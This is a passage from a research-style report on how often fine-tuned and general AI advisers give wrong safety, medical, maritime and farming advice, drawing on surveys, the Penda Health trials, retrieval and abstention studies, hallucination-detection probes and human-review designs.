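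TRADESAFE studied whom workers hold responsible by showing them a safety procedure that contained a mistake. It told some that a person had written the procedure, others that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, and the rest that nobody had reviewed the AI draft. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leaders, 28% the safety department and 9% the employee who handled the document. In total, 56% blamed leaders or the safety department, compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. With three equal groups of about 171 people, the difference between 56% and 49% could be due to chance, but the difference between 56% and 39% probably isn't.

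18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. EHS Today reports that the other 82% said there was no policy, but some of them may not have known whether one existed. TRADESAFE sells safety equipment and benefits from attention to the subject, which is another reason to treat its figures as rough.

A workplace regulator has seen similar faults. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) describes an advisory from WorkSafeNB, the regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, about health and safety documents written with AI. The regulator listed these problems:

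- references to the laws of other Canadian provinces
- references to US safety standards
- inaccurate or incomplete content
- missing hazards or procedures that the particular workplace requires
- risks to privacy and confidentiality

WorkSafeNB told employers who use AI to check that every reference is accurate, current and specific to New Brunswick, and reminded them that they remain responsible for complying with the law. It did not forbid them to use AI. The warning covers AI tools in general, and its list of errors does not include how often they occur.

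Fine-tuning on New Brunswick's rules might make a model less likely to cite another province's law, but it could build in the wrong standard, as the first-aid training answers on choking did. The model also can't account for a hazard found in only one workshop unless someone describes it in the training examples or the question.

A supervisor can correct a safety document before work begins, but an advisory model's answer usually goes straight to the person doing the job. This makes it similar to the unreviewed draft in TRADESAFE's scenario.

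### A false report about a ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

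According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the error and stopped the operation.

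The standard format seems to have made the mistake harder to notice. The report looked like any other rather than like a chatbot's reply, so commanders had less reason to question where the claim came from. The same could happen on a cargo ship if an officer copied a model's answer into a stowage plan, because the next reader would see a normal entry and couldn't tell that nobody had looked it up.

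The officials caught the error only after the military had committed people and aircraft. An earlier check would have used far fewer resources. CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* identifies the chatbot, so the case is not evidence about fine-tuned open-weight models in particular. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

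### A clinical assistant in Kenya

The best field evidence of benefits comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model whose weights are not public. Penda did not fine-tune the model. The software sends it the patient's notes along with instructions, a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and a few worked examples.

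When a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult's model reviews the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 39,849 visits, comparing those where clinicians had the tool with those where they did not. The model reviewed the notes in both groups, but in the comparison group the software logged its responses without showing them to the clinicians. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

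Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the doctors found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits and treatment errors in roughly 55%. With so many errors to correct, even an imperfect assistant could help, as a fallible model could help the untrained bystander in the earlier example.

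The doctors judged the visits from the written records, so part of the improvement could reflect better notes instead of better care. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse the results and selected the doctors. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22%) than the doctors' ratings did.

During the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left almost as many serious problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then coached individual clinicians, told them how they compared with their colleagues, and had respected staff explain the tool's strengths and limits. After that, more clinicians acted on the warnings. The benefit therefore came from the model and the coaching together, and a company that only installs an app may not get it.

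A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that the tool improved patient outcomes. In the records, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

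An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel found 4.2% of the warnings unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This error rate comes from working clinics, but it covers only cases in which the model issued a warning. It does not count mistakes that the model marked with a green tick.

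Clinicians fully followed the red warnings in 195 of the 1,000 cases and ignored them in 232. The panel judged that 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians in these cases probably erred more by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice.

These results transfer poorly to an offline adviser. AI Consult runs on a connected system, and its users are trained clinicians who have formed their own view before the model responds. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a first-aid adviser matters most.

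### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports don't give an error rate per question, because nobody knows how many questions people asked. If a model receives N questions and is right with probability p, and people recognise and report a share d of its wrong answers, then

number of reports = N × (1 − p) × d

Suppose a general chatbot answers a million questions and gets 2% wrong, while a fine-tuned cargo adviser answers 10,000 and gets 20% wrong. If people report one wrong answer in a thousand, there will be 20 reports about the chatbot and two about the cargo adviser. The adviser is ten times as likely to be wrong but receives a tenth as many reports, because it answers far fewer questions. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues' remark that wrong dangerous-goods answers already circulate doesn't show how common they are.

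The share d is probably smallest for confident wrong answers and missing steps, because users are least likely to notice them.

Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI transcription systems evaluated for doctors' use had invented clinical information, such as referrals that never happened, according to Canadian HR Reporter. The fault was common across products, but this count doesn't show how many of a doctor's notes would contain invented information.

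Most reports also lack a comparison with work done without AI. People write faulty safety procedures too, so TRADESAFE's 20% would be more informative alongside the share of workers who had seen an accident linked to a human-written procedure. Success stories lack this comparison as well. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She believed she would have missed it on any other day, but nobody can observe what she would have done without the tool. Korom and colleagues could estimate the tool's benefit only because a similar group of clinicians worked without seeing its warnings.

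To show that a model's wrong answer caused an injury, an investigator would need to know what the person asked, what the model answered and what the person did next, and have some idea of what they would have done otherwise. The ship-boarding case comes closest to meeting this standard, since CNN's sources traced the operation back to the chatbot's claim, but the officials stopped it before anyone was harmed.

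Agweyu and colleagues warn that the Penda trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Reviewers linked none of its 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult. But when no harmful event occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,560. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean over 200 serious harms a year.

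None of this evidence documents an injury traced to advice from a fine-tuned open-weight model, or gives error rates for such a model in regular use. This is weak reassurance because TRADESAFE's results don't identify the tools involved, and some of the injuries its respondents described could have involved such a model. When a model runs offline, the only record of its advice may be on the user's phone, which an accident investigator would have to know to check.

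## Trials of retrieval, abstention and error detection

A model that runs offline leaves little record of its mistakes, so developers try to stop wrong answers before anyone reads them. They can supply the model with relevant text, have it decline questions it may get wrong, or check its answers with an error detector. Researchers have tested all three methods on small models, but rarely on models fine-tuned for one field.

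### How retrieval works on board

*Navigating the Seas of AI* (Guainazzo, Delzanno and colleagues, 2026) describes MarineChat, an offline assistant for sailors on small and medium-sized yachts. Its document store holds 269 pages of a US government pilot book on the coast of Italy, covering depths, winds, hazards and harbour rules. The software splits the text into short, overlapping chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Indexing the pages took about 200 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

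When a sailor asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software selects up to five chunks whose vectors are similar enough. Another model, the reranker, sorts these chunks by relevance to the question. The software then gives the language model the chunks and the question, with instructions to answer in at most three sentences and to admit when it doesn't know. The language models had 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and took 9 to 52 seconds on average to answer on a small computer, which is fast enough for a crew approaching a port.

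The shipboard system of Bența and colleagues adds a keyword search because a search by meaning can overlook an exact term, and a single digit can separate two dangerous goods entries. When a rule changes, a server ashore prepares only the changed passages and sends them by satellite. This update is usually less than 1% of the size of the original file. Bența and colleagues report no accuracy figures. Their design uses Phi-3.5 Mini, which Guainazzo and colleagues also tested, so the MarineChat results give some idea of how the shipboard system might perform.

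### How retrieval fails

On 25 questions about Italian ports, MarineChat's offline search often missed the passage with the answer, and Guainazzo and colleagues describe the factual correctness of its small models as very low. When they uploaded the pilot book to NotebookLM, a Google cloud service, it scored a perfect 1.0 for factual correctness. The book therefore seems to have contained the answers, and the errors seem to have come from MarineChat's search and models.

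These scores are rough, however. The reference answer on winter winds at Trieste describes the Mare Piccolo and the Mare Grande, which are at Taranto, at the other end of Italy. A correct answer about Trieste would have lost marks, so NotebookLM's perfect score is hard to explain.

One test question was whether a boat can land on Pianosa in the Tremiti Islands. According to the pilot book, entry is prohibited within 500 metres of the coast because of unexploded ordnance, but the search returned nothing. Four of the six model versions answered that landing was possible. Another answered no but invented the reason, and only Gemma 2 answered that it didn't know. The software could have prevented these errors by sending a fixed reply, without running the model, whenever the search returned nothing.

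For a question about the depth of the port of Alassio, the search returned descriptions of several harbours. One version gave the depths of a harbour in Sardinia. Four others gave 5.5 metres, close to the expected 5, but the passage they used never names Alassio and mentions a "Quai de Commerce", which suggests a French port. Only one version answered that the text did not give Alassio's depth, and it may have been the only one to interpret the text correctly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that retrieval moves the reliability problem to the search, because a model will accurately quote the wrong passage. A sailor who checked the 5.5-metre answer against its source would find the same figure and could miss the error.

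Models can also give wrong answers when they have the right passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Even when it did, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave some wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. Those models are now old, but every model in the 2026 KrishokChat test still invented some treatments when given the right passage.

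An outdated passage is harder to catch because it is relevant and well written, even though it is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested a similar case with three open-weight models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan took general knowledge questions with their Wikipedia passages and replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song. The model received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer.

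The prompt instructed the models to decline to answer if the passages held too little information. When none of the passages contained an answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When the passages included the altered one, the models answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. An old edition of the IMDG Code could mislead a model in the same way, although an edition number in the passage might show that it is outdated. Deleting superseded passages when new ones arrive protects more reliably than asking the model to detect them.

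### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and the two combined on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models were Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

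| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while the effects of retrieval on accuracy could be due to chance. Retrieval corrected 156 of the general model's mistakes but turned 145 right answers into wrong ones.

Buskila concludes that developers of a small medical adviser should choose a medically trained model before building a search system. That advice may not apply to stowage rules. The exam questions mostly require reasoning about a patient, and the document store held explanations from another exam, not official guidelines. A stowage category is a single entry in a table, so finding the right row nearly answers the question. In DGEval, web search helped far more with such lookups than with multiple-choice questions. MedGemma's training also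 went well beyond the few thousand examples most organisations can afford.

*Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) used a smaller training set, based on Japan's technical standards for rivers and dams. Yasuno turned the standards into a graph that links structures, hazards and techniques to the chapters that cover them. He used a 20-billion-parameter model to write 715 question-answer pairs from the graph, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them with QLoRA. On 100 new questions, the fine-tuned model averaged 2.92 out of 3. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 2.29 by itself and 2.62 with facts retrieved from the graph.

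Yasuno did not test the smaller model before training or with retrieval, so the result is not clear evidence for fine-tuning. The grader was another language model, which by Yasuno's definition was given the question and the answer but no reference answer. The marking scheme rewards specific answers that cite standards and chapters, so a grader that lacked accurate information about the Japanese standards could have given full marks to an answer with an invented chapter number.

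Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model can make it slightly less accurate. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026), the best of three retrieval methods raised an untuned model's accuracy at sorting disaster messages by 13 points. After LoRA training, all three methods lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 points. KrishokChat-4B also did not improve when given the right passage.

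A developer can combine fine-tuning with retrieval by training the model on examples that include passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, RAFT. Each training question comes with one passage that contains the answer and several that don't, and the example answer quotes the relevant passage before drawing its conclusion. For a cargo adviser, the distracting passages could be the entries for similar chemicals. The model would then have to learn to pick acetylene's row over acetone's, as it will need to when advising a ship's crew.

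### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest way to make a model decline to answer is to instruct it to do so. Setiawan compared such instructions with stricter checks. The last column of the table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly when only told to decline if necessary, but declined under the method in that row. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages | Correct answers lost |
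|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to decline | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Decline if the passages are insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 (by definition) |
| Reason about the passages first | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Decline if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

In the checks against memory, the model answers the same question again without any passages, and the software compares the two answers. These checks caught many more planted errors but rejected a third to a half of the correct answers. They would also work badly after a change in the rules. If a model learned the old stowage rule for lithium batteries and the search finds the new one, the answers disagree and the software withholds the correct one. If the search finds the old rule, the answers agree and the software gives the outdated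 advice. Setiawan presents these checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them.

The format of the reply may matter as much as an instruction to decline. Setiawan's software required every reply to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". Even without an instruction to decline, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of the questions when the passages lacked the answer. MarineChat's models had the instruction but no such field, and several of them made up dangers for the port of Naples when the search returned nothing. The tests also differed in other ways, but the field is easy to add.

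Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline to answer. Gekhman and colleagues changed some of the training answers to "I don't know", which prevented far more wrong answers than right ones.

Joren and colleagues had less success when they made the same kind of change with models that used retrieval. In one version, they changed only the examples whose passages were insufficient. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined, and where Mistral's model declined more, it also gave fewer right answers. The choice of examples may explain this, because an insufficient passage is a poor sign that a model can't answer. The larger models in the study answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, relabelled only questions that the model had failed in all 170 attempts.

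Progress since then has been uneven. In RefusalBench, a 2026 test cited by Setiawan, models given a question with several documents were right about whether to refuse less than half the time. KrishokChat-4B almost never declined to answer. Becker and colleagues, however, did improve refusals by editing training answers.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and has separate software decide whether to show its answer. Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the passages were sufficient. This raised the share of shown answers that were right by 2% to 10%, though it didn't help Gemma on a set of questions where only 18.4% of its answers were right. The method is also too slow for most phones. For open-weight models, the confidence score required 20 sampled answers to each question. At the 15 seconds per answer that HandsOnAid took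 on a Pixel 7 Pro, a bystander would wait five minutes to see anything. The model that judged the passages had 24 billion parameters, far more than the adviser.

### What declining can and can't save

Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the software withholds the 300 with the lowest confidence. If those include 70 of the wrong answers, 30 of the remaining 700 are wrong, or 4.3%. The software has also withheld 230 right answers. In general,

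remaining error rate = e × (1 − c) / (1 − d)

where e is the original error rate, c is the share of errors withheld and d is the share of all answers withheld. If confidence carries no information, c equals d. The software then withholds 30 errors along with 270 right answers, and the error rate among the rest stays at 10%.

Fine-tuning can undermine the use of confidence to decide which answers to withhold in two ways. First, it can raise the model's confidence in every answer without changing their order. The same 300 answers are then still the least certain, but a rule such as "decline below 80%" may withhold almost none of them. The developer can fix that by choosing a new cut-off using held-out questions. Second, fine-tuning can make the model as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, in which case no cut-off will help. The Beihang model trained on familiar facts had some of both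 problems, and CogCalib was designed to limit this overconfidence during training.

Whether declining to answer is worthwhile also depends on the cost of checking. The table uses the earlier loss of 5,000 for each wrong answer acted on, and assumes that the user checks every question the model declines and always finds the right answer.

| Policy | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost if a check costs 5 | Total cost if a check costs 500 |
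|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every answer | 100 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Check 300, with informative confidence | 30 | 151,500 | 300,000 |
| Check 300, with uninformative confidence | 70 | 351,500 | 500,000 |
| Check every answer | 0 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

For an officer who has the Code at hand, checking every answer is by far the best option, however reliable the model's confidence is. Having the model decline to answer is most useful when checking is difficult but possible, and only if its confidence helps predict which answers are wrong. When the model declines, a bystander who can't check at all is left with 300 unanswered questions.

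### Detecting invented details as the model writes

A model's internal activity can contain signs of error that its wording doesn't show. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to flag invented names, dates, figures and citations as the model writes. They first had open-weight models write long, detailed answers on many subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out these details, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as invented.

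The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

The detector, called a linear probe, reads the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the network computes for each token at a layer near its end. It calculates

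p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned from the labels and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A detail's score is the highest p among its tokens, so a date is flagged if just its last two digits look wrong. An average would be more likely to hide them. A stronger version also trains LoRA matrices in the layers below the probe.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Caught" is the share of invented details flagged at a threshold that also flags 10% of the true ones.

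| Detector | AUROC, general topics | Caught, general topics | AUROC, health | Caught, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.76 | 36% | 0.65 | 20% |
| Agreement among samples | 0.72 | 27% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.86 | 58% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 68% |

The probes carried over well to health questions, which were not part of the training data, but they would still raise many false alarms. If a set of answers contained 900 true details and 100 invented ones, the best probe would flag 90 of the true details and 68 of the invented ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

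Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised accuracy, but reducing wrong answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the right ones. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

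Some of the most dangerous errors in advice contain nothing invented. In "Acetylene may go under deck", the gas and the place are both real, and the error is in connecting them. The researchers say their method does not reliably catch such errors, although the probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics well, which suggests that they detect more than fake names. No probe of this type can flag the missing tourniquet, because it scores only the words the model writes.

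### Whether a detector survives fine-tuning

Obeso and colleagues trained and tested their probes on chat models as released, so their results don't establish whether a probe still works after a developer fine-tunes the model. If fine-tuning changes a token's hidden state by δ, the sum inside the probe's formula changes by w · δ. When that change is the same for every token, the ranking stays the same and the developer only has to reset the threshold. But the probe can get worse at telling true details from invented ones if the change differs between them, and its output would not reveal this.

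Tests across models suggest that a developer could avoid the problem by leaving the probe on the base model and running the fine-tuned model's answers through that model. When a probe on one model was tested on text written by another, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. LoRA keeps the original weights, so the software could switch off the domain update and run the finished answer through them. This takes extra time, and the warning comes after the answer instead of during it.

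The base model may also lack facts that the fine-tuning added, so the probe could flag a correct new stowage rule as invented. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on smaller models did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models lacked the knowledge to recognise true statements.

Retraining the probe after fine-tuning would be more direct. For three of the models in the study, 2,000 labelled long answers each were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 with LoRA. Labelling is difficult for dangerous goods because the official Code is a paid publication. A web search would fail to confirm many true stowage details, and the labelling process would count them as invented. A shipping company would have to label the answers against its own copy of the Code.

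## Proposed pre-release tests and human review

No technical remedy removes every wrong answer, so a developer still has to measure how often the finished adviser is wrong, and someone has to decide who checks its answers once people use it. Researchers and public agencies have proposed tests before release and human review during use. Hardly anyone has tried these proposals on fine-tuned advisers, but the earlier experiments give reasons to prefer some of them.

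### Testing the model before release

The most basic test is to ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions. Porwal, Yasuno and Reza and their colleagues did not do this, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning helped. The developer should also compare the answers question by question. Suppose the base model gets 300 of 500 cargo questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 350. Fine-tuning may have corrected 60 answers and introduced 10 new mistakes, or corrected 150 and introduced 100. The totals are the same in both cases, so someone should review the new mistakes before crews use the model.

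Training also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and the random starting values in one of LoRA's two matrices, so a different seed produces a different model from the same data. In Paramkusham's tests of small models, some of the apparent gains were only about twice the variation between repeated runs. Training with several seeds shows whether the method works reliably, but the developer still has to test the specific model the crew will use.

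The test score of a model chosen as the best of several tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose five models would each get 80% right in the long run, and each takes a test of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 85% by luck. A second set of questions, not used to choose the model, gives a fairer estimate.

The questions should call for free-text answers, because that is what users will read. Gemma 4 31B scored 22 percentage points lower on the IMDG Code when it had no answer options, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would leave out a vital step, such as applying a tourniquet. Graders can check each answer against a list of these steps. Some questions should lie outside the model's field, since a sailor may ask a cargo model about a burn. Others should leave out a necessary detail, to test whether the model asks for it.

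Grading should reflect how much harm a mistake could do, through weights like DGEval's or, better, a minimum score for each dangerous topic. A test with few dangerous questions can be enough to rule out a bad model, but not to show that a model's advice is safe to follow unchecked. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to harms at Penda's clinics, a model would have to answer about 3,000 dangerous questions without error to show the 99.9% accuracy that the cargo example required. HandsOnAid's test had 11 life-threatening questions, so even a perfect score on those would have been compatible with an error rate as high as 24%.

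Hidden questions, such as DGEval's, stop developers from training on the answers. But they become less useful with repeated testing, because each time a developer adjusts the model in response to its score, the model fits those particular questions a little better.

The system needs a new test after any change, including a new edition of the rules, a different instruction or a more compressed copy of the weights. After one more pass through the training data, KrishokChat-4B's share of correct answers fell from 36% to zero when it was given no passage. A developer could reuse one fixed set of dangerous questions in every test, to catch answers that were once right but are now wrong, and add new questions each time.

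### A test plan for a farm adviser

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, from June 2026, sets out a plan for building and testing a farm adviser based on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained no model, so the plan has no results. It calls for five kinds of test question: general knowledge, pests and diseases, cultivation, government policy, and requests that the model should refuse, such as one for an illegal dose. Agricultural experts score the answers from 1 to 5 on six points:

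| Point | What the expert checks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the answer agree with agricultural science, policy or standards? |
| Evidence | Do the retrieved passages directly support it? |
| Completeness | Does it cover causes, reasons, actions and limits? |
| Usefulness in practice | Can a farmer understand it and carry it out? |
| Safety | Does it avoid unsafe doses, illegal pesticides, misleading diagnoses and absolute promises? |
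| Uncertainty | Does it admit when evidence is thin or someone must inspect the crop? |

The scores for completeness and uncertainty address missing steps and unjustified confidence, which most of the earlier tests ignored. However, the plan has no pass mark and no rule for combining the scores. An answer that gets 5 on five points and 1 on safety averages 4.3, which looks excellent. HandsOnAid's marking scheme prevented this by capping any answer that broke a safety rule at 1 out of 5.

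When the software identifies a question as high-risk, it searches official material and checks whether it has found enough evidence. It then answers, refuses or passes the question to a person, and records what happened. For pesticides, the model should cite the label or an official standard, and never suggest an unapproved dose or an unclear mixture. For a diseased crop, it should offer possible causes and ways to check them, not a firm diagnosis from a written description. It should mention soil tests when asked about fertiliser and should never promise a yield.

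These rules are sensible, but a small model may not be able to follow them. Joren and colleagues judged whether passages were sufficient using a 24-billion-parameter model, three times the size of Qwen3-8B. The software could also fail to recognise a dangerous question, in which case the later safeguards would not start.

Under the plan, developers would record the seed, the hardware, the software version and the number of training passes, and report how much the experts agreed. The plan does not include training with several seeds or giving the base model the same questions. A developer who followed only this plan would learn how good the answers were but not whether fine-tuning had improved them.

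### Expert approval in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL*, from July 2026, describes a farm adviser in which a person approves the advice before the farmer sees it. The reviewers are agricultural extension officers, trained civil servants who advise farmers in a particular district. The system works in six steps:

1. A farmer reports a pest through a phone app.
2. The software looks for an approved answer to a similar earlier case.
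3. If it finds none, a language model turns the report into a search of a pesticide database and drafts advice from the results.
4. An automatic audit checks that each chemical has a registration, suits the crop's growth stage and stays within the dose limit. Drafts that fail go back for rewriting.
5. An extension officer approves or edits the draft.
6. The approved answer joins the store, ready for reuse.

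To decide whether an old answer fits a new report, the software computes

s = 0.6 × g + 0.4 × d

where g measures how well the locations match and d how similar the descriptions of the damage are. It reuses the answer if s is at least 0.83 and the crop, pest and growth stage all match exactly. When the locations match perfectly, g is 1 and d needs to be only 0.575. Two farmers in the same place could therefore describe rather different damage and get the same advice. The paper describes reused answers as going out immediately but also describes officers as validating all drafts, so it is unclear whether an officer looks at a reused answer again.

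The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through five versions of the system, using a small commercial model and a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged to break none of the pesticide rules.

| Version | GPT-5.4 nano | Open-weight Qwen3.5 9B variant |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62 | 44 |
| Retrieval of text passages | 71 | 53 |
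| Database search | 83 | 68 |
| Automatic audit and rewriting | 89 | 79 |
| Full system, with reuse of approved answers | 94 | 86 |

Both models improved most when a database search replaced text passages. A search by meaning can find a passage about a chemical, but a database can show whether that chemical is registered for maize at a given growth stage. The same design would suit stowage categories, which are also entries in a table. With the full system, 14% of the open-weight model's answers still broke at least one rule. The simulation included no officers, so it does not show how many of those answers they would have stopped.

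The software reused approved answers for 739 of the 1,240 reports. If 79% of the open-weight model's other answers followed the rules, the same rate as without reuse, then only about 91% of the reused answers did. An answer that an officer approved for one case can still be wrong for the next.

In a separate trial, officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions. They accepted 116 (86%) and made substantive changes to the other 19. They added local pesticide brand names or exact dilution rates to 16 of the 19 and strengthened the safety advice in nine. The researchers counted every accepted draft as correct, so any mistake an officer missed raised the system's score. A second expert could have estimated how often officers missed mistakes by rechecking a sample of the accepted drafts.

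The same 135 decisions were also used to test the language model that judged the simulated answers. The model flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and two that they had accepted. The paper reports the model's accuracy as 91.9%, but these counts give 96.3%. Both figures measure agreement with the officers, so they can't reveal errors that the officers and the model both missed.

### Which errors get past a reviewer

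Reviewers are likely to catch more of the wrong answers that sound doubtful. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, of which 60 contain some expression of doubt and 40 sound confident. A reviewer catches 90% of the doubtful errors and 50% of the confident ones. The number that gets through is

60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.5 = 6 + 20 = 26.

In this example, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.6%, but 20 of the 26 remaining errors sound confident. Confident errors rise from 40% of all errors to 77%. The catch rates are invented, but the example may start with too few confident errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, about 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. If the example started with 75 confident errors and 25 doubtful ones, the same reviewer would miss 40, nearly all of them confident.

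The benefit also depends on what users would have done without a reviewer. In the first mix, suppose users look up every answer that sounds doubtful and act on the rest. Without review, they act on the 40 confident errors. With review, they act on 20 if they keep checking doubtful answers, but on 26 if they stop checking because an expert has approved everything. In the Ghanaian survey, 34 of 36 farmers agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. That trust is reasonable only if the officers catch most of the errors.

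An organisation can measure this by slipping known errors into the drafts, as Salvi and colleagues did with their language-model judges. It can also have the reviewer look up the rule before reading the draft, so that a confident tone has less influence. But a reviewer who looks up every rule takes longer and does much of the work the model was supposed to save.

### Review before, after and by the user

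| Kind of check | Can it stop the first wrong answer? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review before the reply | Yes | An expert sees each new answer | Delay and the expert's time |
| Expert review of samples afterwards | No | Finds mistakes that recur | Misses most rare mistakes |
| Checking by the user | Yes | Works without a connection | Needs time, a reliable source and a reason to check |

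Experts soon run out of time to review answers. The 30 Ghanaian officers supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, although a few very large figures probably raise that average. If every farmer sent one question a week and each review took three minutes, an officer would spend 74 hours a week on reviews. Reusing approved answers at the rate seen in the simulation would cut this to about 30 hours, but only if nobody reviewed the reused answers.

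Reviewing a sample takes far less time than reviewing every answer. If an expert reads a random 5% of answers, a mistake that occurs once has a 5% chance of being in the sample, while one that the model repeats in 50 answers has a 92% chance. A sample is therefore likely to include an outdated stowage rule that the model applies to every battery shipment, but likely to miss a single bad answer about a rare chemical. The expert also has to recognise the mistake, and by then someone may have acted on it. If the adviser works offline, the device must store its answers and send them to the expert when it next connects.

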